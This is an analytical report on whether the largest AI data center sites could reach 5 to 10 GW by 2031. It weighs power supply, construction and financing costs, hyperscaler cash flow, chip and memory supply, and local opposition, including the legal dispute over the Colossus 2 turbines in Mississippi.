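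A 5 GW site is possible by the end of 2031, but only in a few places. The most promising arrangement is for a utility to build power plants for the site and use the rest of the grid as reserve. Hyperion follows this model. At Meta's usual ratio of total to IT power, a site with 5 GW of IT power needs roughly 6 GW, which Hyperion's planned generation of more than 7 GW would cover. But the utility expects the first 1.5 GW only at the end of 2028, so it would have to add the rest within three years. SpaceXAI could also reach 5 GW if it gets a large grid connection to combine with its turbines.

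A 10 GW site is much harder to power. If it relied entirely on its own gas plants, it would need about as much generation as the IEA expects at all the world's data centers combined in 2030. Its owner could make this easier by spreading purchases over several years, mixing gas with grid power, or using solar panels and batteries, which avoid the wait for turbines but need a lot of land. Few developers have chosen solar and batteries so far. Better Data Center Project estimates that renewables will provide less than 20% of the energy from currently proposed dedicated power supplies by 2032.

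With a five-year wait for turbines, a company planning 10 GW in one place by the end of 2031 should be placing very large orders by early 2027. The largest known order for Colossus 2, 1.9 GW of turbines from Doosan, is about a tenth of the generation such a site would need to run without the grid.

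## Whether money, demand and chips will last

At current prices, a site with 10 GW of IT power would cost about $380 billion, roughly half of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest in 2026. These companies can afford the 2 to 3 GW sites now under construction. But big technology companies as a group now spend more on capital projects than their businesses bring in. Growth increasingly depends on lenders and shareholders, who could lose confidence well before 2031.

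### What a gigawatt costs

In November 2025, Epoch AI put the typical cost of an AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to IT hardware and $14 billion to the building, cooling, electrical equipment, labor and land. A gigawatt of server power corresponds to 1.14 GW of IT power, so this is $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The price has hardly changed since then. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that New Carlisle had cost $39.3 billion for 1,037 MW, or about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

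Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. The table uses $38 billion per gigawatt, with Huang's figure as a high case. The 2.3 GW row is for Fairwater Wisconsin's planned 2,263 MW, and the 80 GW row is for a site that follows the recent trend through 2031.

| IT power | Chips and other IT hardware | Building, cooling, power equipment | Total | High case |
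|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | $26 billion | $12 billion | $38 billion | $50 billion |
| 2.3 GW | $59 billion | $27 billion | $86 billion | $113 billion |
| 10 GW | $260 billion | $120 billion | $380 billion | $500 billion |
| 80 GW | $2,080 billion | $960 billion | $3,040 billion | $4,000 billion |

The hardware also ages much faster than the building. Google told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centers 7 to 40 years (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Replacing the hardware every six years would cost the owner of a 10 GW site about $43 billion a year.

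### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown by about 70% a year since early 2023. Their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, had grown by about 23% a year. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

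*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of the year, more than the $542.9 billion in cash flow they generated. Spending had never exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011. In the third quarter, Amazon was $33.5 billion short, Alphabet $9.1 billion and Meta $2.1 billion, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Meta's shortfall came about a year earlier than its trend had implied. Alphabet's was partly due to a $5.2 billion European fine, but the company would have been short without it.

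The companies have already cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, so further cuts would free up little more cash. Most of the additional money now has to come from outside the companies. Microsoft priced $25 billion of bonds on October 29, its first sale of dollar bonds since 2017.

The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. A single 10 GW site would cost more than these hyperscaler bonds would raise in the whole year. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Not everybody always wins’* that a wider count of AI-related debt worldwide had reached about $450 billion by early September.

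### How growth could stop

A halt would probably begin with disappointing revenue, because AI companies have promised to pay for computing far into the future while their customers have made few such promises. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and the infrastructure around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, and the company expects to incur about $381 billion more by the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that some of the contracts require payment even for capacity Anthropic does not use, while its customers can leave at any time.

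Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October. If revenue stayed at that level, the payments due from late 2027 would exceed it. Anthropic warns investors that its growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

A shortfall in AI revenue would hurt more than one company. Anthropic is the only known user of New Carlisle and a major tenant at Colossus 2, so the owners of the two largest sites depend on the same customer. Suppliers have also guaranteed some of the debt that pays for their own products. In a shortfall, they would lose sales and have to cover their customers' missed payments at the same time.

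The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments add up to more than $4 trillion, and thinks these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue. Investors are already nervous. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November before prices partly recovered.

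The essay *AI Capex Arms Race* compares the boom to a leveraged buyout, in which a buyer borrows heavily and hopes the purchase will earn more than the loan costs. It asks what would happen if the cost of inference fell 100-fold before owners had written off their hardware. This would hurt owners if prices fell too and customers didn't increase their use enough to compensate.

Even without a crash, total spending cannot keep growing at its recent pace. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its previous share, according to Epoch AI. If this investment grew by 70% a year and the economy by 5%, it would reach about 16% of GDP by early 2031.

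Financial analysts expect a plateau much sooner. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $1.2 trillion would pay for about 32 GW a year across all the companies' sites. If the largest site doubled in capacity every 10 months, it would add about 45 GW in 2031 alone, at a cost of $1.7 trillion. Unless the consensus is far too low, the companies will not spend enough to reach the projected 80 GW.

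The consensus spending forecast has been too low recently. For 2026, it rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Analysts always predict that spending will level off the year after next, which may reflect how they make forecasts more than what companies will spend.

### Why lenders have kept lending

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The study identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Much of this debt was arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged, so lenders were counting on future growth.

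The largest deal provided $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money, buys the hardware and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who can claim the hardware if Anthropic defaults. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
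|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Part B's lenders are repaid last and have no guarantee, yet they asked for only 2.75 percentage points more than A2's lenders. That suggests they thought a default was fairly unlikely. But part B is only 13% of the total, so the deal is better evidence of confidence in Broadcom than in Anthropic.

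Five data center projects borrowed another $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. Fluidstack, the intermediary between the developers and Anthropic, has agreed to rent the buildings, and Google guarantees part of the rent. Lake Mariner, one of the five, pays 7.75% interest despite the guarantee, so lenders still saw real risks.

These guarantees are an example of the circular financing that worries the Bank of England. The Bank's concern about how the financial system would handle a shock does not really contradict Epoch AI's analysis, which is about whether companies can raise money now. Guarantees that speed up construction in 2027 can also deepen a downturn in 2029.

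Hyperscalers use similar methods to build more than they could fund alone. Meta has a 20% stake in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, according to Fitzgerald. It will contribute 20% of the money and start paying rent in 2028 and 2029, so outside investors bear most of the initial cost.

Companies can have negative cash flow and still be profitable, because they pay for a data center at once but count the cost against profits over several years. When Epoch AI compared the five companies in June, all were profitable and their profits were growing. Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to Phillips (2026) in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, although its shares fell 7% after it reported the shortfall. S&P Global Ratings expects the cash flow of six large companies to recover only by 2029, 王 reports,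 so investors would have to wait about three years.

### What a gigawatt has to earn

Whether investors stay patient depends on revenue. The table shows an estimate of the revenue that the owner of one gigawatt of IT power needs each year to cover its costs and repay its investors with 8% interest. That rate is close to what lenders receive on the riskier loans to Anthropic's projects.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
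|---|---|---|
| IT hardware | $26 billion, repaid over 6 years | $5.6 billion |
| Building, cooling, power equipment | $12 billion, repaid over 20 years | $1.2 billion |
| Electricity | 1.3 GW at 70% average use, $80 per megawatt-hour | $0.6 billion |
| Staff, maintenance and other costs | Rough guess | $0.6 billion |
| Total | | $8.0 billion |

The total depends most on how long the hardware stays useful. If better chips made the old ones worthless after three years, the total would rise to about $12.5 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would add only 8%, which is one reason companies accept expensive on-site power.

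Current rents seem to be above $8 billion per gigawatt a year. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for the two Memphis sites, which together have about 1.6 GW of IT power. That would be about $9.5 billion per gigawatt if Anthropic used every chip, but it shares the sites with others, so the true rent is higher. These rents may not last, because the agreements are easy to cancel.

An AI company needs more revenue per gigawatt than its landlord does, because it also has to pay its staff and other expenses. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, out of revenue of $17 billion. It was profitable on an adjusted basis, as Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, notes. If computing takes up the same share of revenue elsewhere, one gigawatt has to bring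 in about $14 billion a year from customers:

$8.0 billion ÷ (10 ÷ 17) ≈ $13.6 billion

A 2.3 GW site would then need about $31 billion a year and a 10 GW site about $136 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion could support roughly 6 GW, but that revenue figure is extrapolated from about a month of sales. Actual revenue in the third quarter would support only 5 GW. Still, annualized revenue grew ninefold in ten months, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It would have to grow about 70% more to pay for a 10 GW site, and the company would need to concentrate most of its computing there.

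The spending is harder to justify for the industry as a whole. If all $777 billion of hyperscaler spending in 2026 went into AI data centers, it would pay for about 20 GW, and the owners would need another $164 billion of revenue a year to justify it. In the third quarter, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google grew by 39%, 48% and 103%. Their combined quarterly revenue was about $39 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase of $157 billion at an annual rate.

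So demand is roughly keeping up with investment. The comparison makes demand look stronger by counting some cloud revenue that has nothing to do with AI, as well as Google's sales of TPU systems. But it also leaves out Meta's advertising revenue, and much of the capacity that companies paid for in 2026 has yet to earn anything. If spending reaches $1.1 trillion in 2027, the additional revenue needed would rise to about $230 billion a year.

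Customers have shown little sign of losing interest so far. Anthropic could not supply enough capacity for its paying users in the spring, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less capacity.

### Chips, packaging and memory

Chip production limits how much computing capacity companies can buy. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's new Rubin chips reach customers.

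The largest site has been growing faster than this. Its computing capacity has increased 3.3-fold a year, so it has been taking a rising share of the world's chips. If its share stayed constant from now on, and chips kept improving by a factor of 1.4 a year in computing per watt, its power would grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year:

2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8

That is a doubling every 14 months, which would bring the largest site to about 23 GW at the end of 2031 instead of 80 GW.

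A 10 GW site would need about half of the chips sold worldwide in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives its growth as 2.6 times in a year. If that rate held for 2026, manufacturers added about 24 million. Colossus 2 has 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, the added chips need about 20 GW, and a 10 GW site would hold 11.8 million. The hyperscalers' spending for 2026 would also buy about 20 GW, though both estimates are rough.

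No company could get half of the world's chips in one year, but a site that opens by 2031 can use chips made over several years of larger output.

| Supply of new chips | IT power they need per year | Share for 10 GW in one year | Share if spread over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2026 | About 20 GW | 50% | 17% |
| 2030, if hyperscalers spend $1.2 trillion a year | About 32 GW | 32% | 11% |
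| 2030, if the computing sold keeps doubling every nine months | About 200 GW | 5% | 2% |

The last row is unrealistic because one year's chips would need more than 40% of the current average output of US power plants. The middle row is a better guide. An 11% share for three years is large for one site, but a company that already buys a substantial part of the world's supply could obtain it.

Two manufacturing steps, making high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, are the most likely to keep the output of AI chips low. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor on a shared base, and the processor can't be used until a factory with the right equipment has done this. The IEA's November outlook lists both among the shortages that are slowing data centers.

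Three companies make most of the world's DRAM, the type of memory in these stacks. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said in May that tight supply gave these companies unprecedented power over prices, according to *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects memory and processors, not electricity, to limit AI by 2030, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a set of second-hand notes on his views.

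Output can still rise quickly where buyers have ordered ahead. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing capacity of the previous quarter's shipments. Those TPUs are equivalent to 2 million H100s, which is more than the whole of Colossus 2. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald, and smaller buyers will find it hard to compete with orders of that size. A shortage is therefore likely to reduce the number of large sites before it reduces the size of the largest.

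### One company could still build the largest site

A fall in total AI spending would not necessarily stop the largest site from growing. Building a 10 GW site over four years would cost about $95 billion a year. That is 41% of Microsoft's annualized operating cash flow from the third quarter of 2026, 56% of Alphabet's and 72% of Meta's. If its other businesses held up, Microsoft could pay for the site without borrowing, even if the bond market closed to AI companies.

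In a downturn, even a company that could afford a giant new data center might not want to build one. Shareholders would press it to save money, and it would have little reason to build if its existing sites had spare capacity. The company most likely to build then is one whose leader controls it and sees rivals' weakness as an opportunity. Zuckerberg has that control at Meta, and the company is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening his control, according to Phillips.

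Money for AI can also be ample while the largest site doesn't grow. The five projects in Epoch AI's case study average 286 MW, and the largest has 430 MW. Lenders financed more than a gigawatt of capacity across these projects, but none is a gigawatt site. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers, which makes it another possible builder of a record site.

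A downturn in 2027 or 2028 would come too late to stop much of the construction due by 2028, but it would affect sites planned for 2031 just as their owners have to order turbines and start construction. Chips make up about two thirds of a site's cost, and owners buy most of them only when the buildings are nearly ready. If money ran short in 2028, an owner could finish the buildings and leave some of them empty. The site would then have far less IT power than its size in satellite images suggests.

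## Whether communities and governments will allow it

A company with enough money, chips and electricity still needs permission to build. Most Americans oppose AI data centers near their homes, and opposition grew during 2026. This opposition has led to local bans, a statewide pause in New York and a federal lawsuit over the turbines that power Colossus 2. But the known delays at the largest sites have come from late power plants and changes in company plans.

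### How strong the opposition is

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of U.S. adults surveyed on March 2–18, 2026, opposed a data center for AI in their area, including the 48% of all adults who were strongly opposed. Another 27% were in favor. By comparison, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and that share has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. Half of the data center opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, such as water and energy, while 55% of supporters mentioned jobs.

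How such questions are worded seems to matter a great deal. A survey that ended the same month found only 49% opposed to new data centers in their area, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*. Gallup's explicit mention of AI may explain part of the gap. The trend in opposition is clearer than its level, since Annenberg's figure rose to 61% in its next survey, conducted June 16–July 19.

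Pew Research Center found a similar shift when it asked whether data centers are mostly good or mostly bad for various things. The table shows the share of US adults who answered "mostly bad", as reported in *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026). The later survey, of 10,548 adults, ran from July 20 to August 9.

| Subject | January 2026 | Summer 2026 | Increase |
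|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors' quality of life | 30% | 49% | 19 points |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 points |
| Household energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 points |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 points |

Some of this increase may come from greater awareness. In January, Pew Research Center (2026) asked this question only of the roughly three quarters of adults who had heard at least a little about data centers.

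In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters in at least 38 U.S. jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centers, according to *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026). The country has more than 3,000 counties, so developers still have many other places to try.

### Where a project can fail

A developer's first hurdle is usually zoning. If the land is not zoned for industry, a city or county has to vote to rezone it. A refusal can end the project before construction starts, though the developer can try again with a new plan or look for another town.

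Developers also need air permits for backup generators and for any gas turbines on site. These permits are harder to get in places that fail federal smog standards, because a new polluter there may have to pay for offsets, which are cuts in pollution from other sources nearby. Water can be an obstacle too, but it is more likely to change a site's design than to stop the project, because the developer can often switch to cooling that evaporates less water and uses more electricity.

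Utility tariffs, the prices and conditions that state regulators approve for electricity, can make a site more expensive. New York is preparing rules that will require data centers to pay more for energy or supply their own. Pressure for such rules will probably grow where power is scarce. PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement in its auction for 2028/29, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026). But higher electricity prices alone are unlikely to stop a giant site, since doubling them would add only about 8% to its yearly cost.

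Opponents can also go to court, even after a site has its permits and is running.

### The dispute over the turbines for Colossus 2

The most important legal case for a gigawatt site concerns the power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that supplies Colossus 2. It involves two sets of gas turbines. SpaceXAI installed the first on trailers without air permits and has a permit for the second, a permanent plant with 41 turbines.

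| Date | Turbines | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Temporary | Mississippi's environmental regulator tells the company they need no permit |
| March 10, 2026 | Permanent | The state permit board approves all 41 |
| April 2026 | Temporary | The civil rights organization NAACP sues the company |
| October 19, 2026 | Temporary | A federal court refuses the Justice Department's request to end the suit |
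| October 30, 2026 | Temporary | The court refuses the company's request to dismiss the suit |
| November 9–10, 2026 | Permanent | After a hearing, the permit board upholds its approval |

The NAACP's lawsuit against xAI depends on whether a turbine on a trailer is a "mobile source" of pollution, which would exempt it from air permits. Mississippi's regulator thought it was, and also called the turbines temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. Judge Debra M. Brown disagreed. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports her finding that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but that the court did not have to follow that view.

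The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* describes the ruling as a finding that the plant's construction likely broke state air rules. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) stresses that the judge decided only whether the case could continue. Both accounts are consistent with the ruling, which rejected SpaceXAI's main defense but left the case undecided. The company has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the suit, saying the military relies on Grok, the company's AI model, for targeting.

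The NAACP is seeking pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as one violation a day for a full year, the maximum would be:

27 × $124,426 × 365 ≈ $1.2 billion

Anthropic pays SpaceX about that much every month for computing in Memphis, so even the maximum fine would not make the site unprofitable. An order to switch off the temporary turbines would do far more damage, because they supplied all of the site's power in mid-May. Without them, Colossus 2 would have to run on grid power and whatever part of the permanent plant was ready.

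That makes the permit for the permanent plant more valuable. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that the company estimates the 41 turbines could release over 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, along with more than 1,300 tons of other harmful pollution. Hundreds of people turned out to denounce the project in February, and no resident spoke in favor of it at the March hearing, but the state permit board approved it unanimously. The NAACP appealed, partly because the permit requires no emissions offsets even though the Memphis area fails the federal smog standard. The board rejected the appeal in November, as Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*.

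The lawsuit has not visibly slowed the growth of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. The data center had about 490 MW of IT power when the NAACP sued in April and 1,246 MW two days before the court ruled on a preliminary question in October.

The next company may find this harder to repeat. If the ruling stands, companies in Mississippi will no longer be able to avoid air permits by keeping turbines on trailers, and judges elsewhere may read similar rules the same way. Rented turbines would still arrive sooner than new ones, but they could not run until they had a permit.

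### What has held back other gigawatt sites

Three other gigawatt projects have been late or have shrunk. Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion are behind schedule because they are waiting for gas plants, and OpenAI dropped its plan to expand in Abilene. Microsoft then took the site next door, which suggests that the community was still willing to host more data centers.

These examples probably make opposition look weaker than it is. Epoch AI adds a site only after construction starts, so its database would never include a giant campus whose land a county had refused to rezone. AIAIAI.FYI tries to fill this gap by listing contested, blocked and canceled projects. In mid-November it listed eight, next to 96 sites from Epoch AI, but the list is short and checked by hand, so 8 out of 104 is not a failure rate. Canceled or stalled projects are common across the industry, and lack of local consent is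 only one cause.

Early refusals matter more for 2031 than for 2028. The largest sites due in 2028 are already under construction, while many that could set records in 2031 have not yet had a zoning vote.

### Governments that slow construction and governments that speed it up

New York has gone further than any other US state in restricting data centers. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to one year on state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. The state will use the time to study how these data centers affect energy, water and air, according to the governor's press release, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* (WebWire). The pause ends once the state has set its standards, and applications already accepted as complete can go ahead. In June, the legislature had passed a stricter bill that would apply to data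 centers of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

The order affects a large amount of proposed capacity. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers to New York's grid by May, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. The development it halts is much smaller, worth $10 billion according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for only about 260 MW of IT power, or about 830 MW if the $10 billion excludes chips. The pause has little direct effect on the record for the largest data center because none of the five largest planned sites is in New York.

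It could have more influence as a model for other states. Linklaters counts more than 300 data center bills, though these may not become law. A national pause would be the most direct limit on the largest site. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in March and said he would introduce legislation, according to Particle.news' *Pew Survey Shows Rising Public Opposition to Data Centers*. The legislation has little chance of becoming law while Donald Trump, a vocal supporter of data centers, is president.

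His administration has also tried to protect Colossus 2 by asking to join the NAACP's lawsuit as a plaintiff and then dismiss it, arguing that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection (Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). The court refused, so federal support does not remove every local obstacle. State support has been more useful to SpaceXAI, because Mississippi first let the company run turbines without a permit and then approved the permanent plant.

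Some other governments can offer developers more certainty that a project will be allowed. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, plans a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, and residents there have few ways to block a project the state wants. But the campus still depends on US permission to import advanced chips. Its first large project should have far less computing capacity in 2028 than Fairwater Wisconsin.

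Malaysia has moved faster. AIAIAI.FYI lists two sites in the state of Johor, both run by DayOne, with 473 and 422 MW of IT power in November. They are among the largest outside the United States. Once cooling is included, though, their listed planned capacity is no more than they already have. China can also build quickly, but Chinese companies have limited access to the best chips.

Access to chips and capital has so far mattered more than public consent in determining how large data centers get. All five of the largest known sites are in the United States, where residents can sue, vote and turn out in large numbers at hearings. If public consent were the main limit on size, the largest sites would probably be in countries where residents have the least say.

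### Whether opposition cancels, moves or concentrates growth

Opposition could lead companies to cancel projects, build on remote land or extend campuses that a community has already accepted. Current construction is split about evenly between the last two. The five largest planned sites should add about 7.1 GW of IT power from late 2026 onward. Extensions of three operating campuses (Fairwater Wisconsin, New Carlisle and Colossus 2) account for 3.3 GW of this, or 46%. The rest is at two new sites, Hyperion in rural Louisiana and Stargate New Mexico.

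About 87% of existing US data centers are in urban areas, but most new ones are planned for rural areas (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*). Large campuses need cheap land and strong power lines, so opposition is probably not the main reason for this shift. Gallup found no meaningful difference in opposition between urban and rural residents, so the advantage of a remote site is mainly that it has fewer neighbors to object. Opposition was highest in the Midwest (76%) and South (75%), where four of the five largest planned sites are.

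An existing campus already has zoning and utility service, and often a local government that depends on its taxes. A pause on new permits makes such a campus more valuable, because rivals cannot easily start another nearby. Splitting the same capacity among ten towns would require ten approvals, and each site could still be far above a threshold like New York's 50 MW. Opposition therefore gives companies a reason to concentrate growth, which partly offsets the technical case for spreading it over linked sites.

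But a campus that gets permission for one phase may not get it for the next. New Carlisle's 14 additional buildings needed a new air permit application, and Colossus 2 faced its largest legal challenge only after it began to grow. A campus that expands from 2 GW to 5 or 10 GW will need more power plants and transmission lines, and opponents can contest the approval of each one. A 5 GW site needs continued approval from only one state and one county, so opposition is more likely to delay it than to stop it. The risk is greater for a 10 GW site, because its owner would need several rounds of approval before the end of 2031 and could lose a year or more in any of them.
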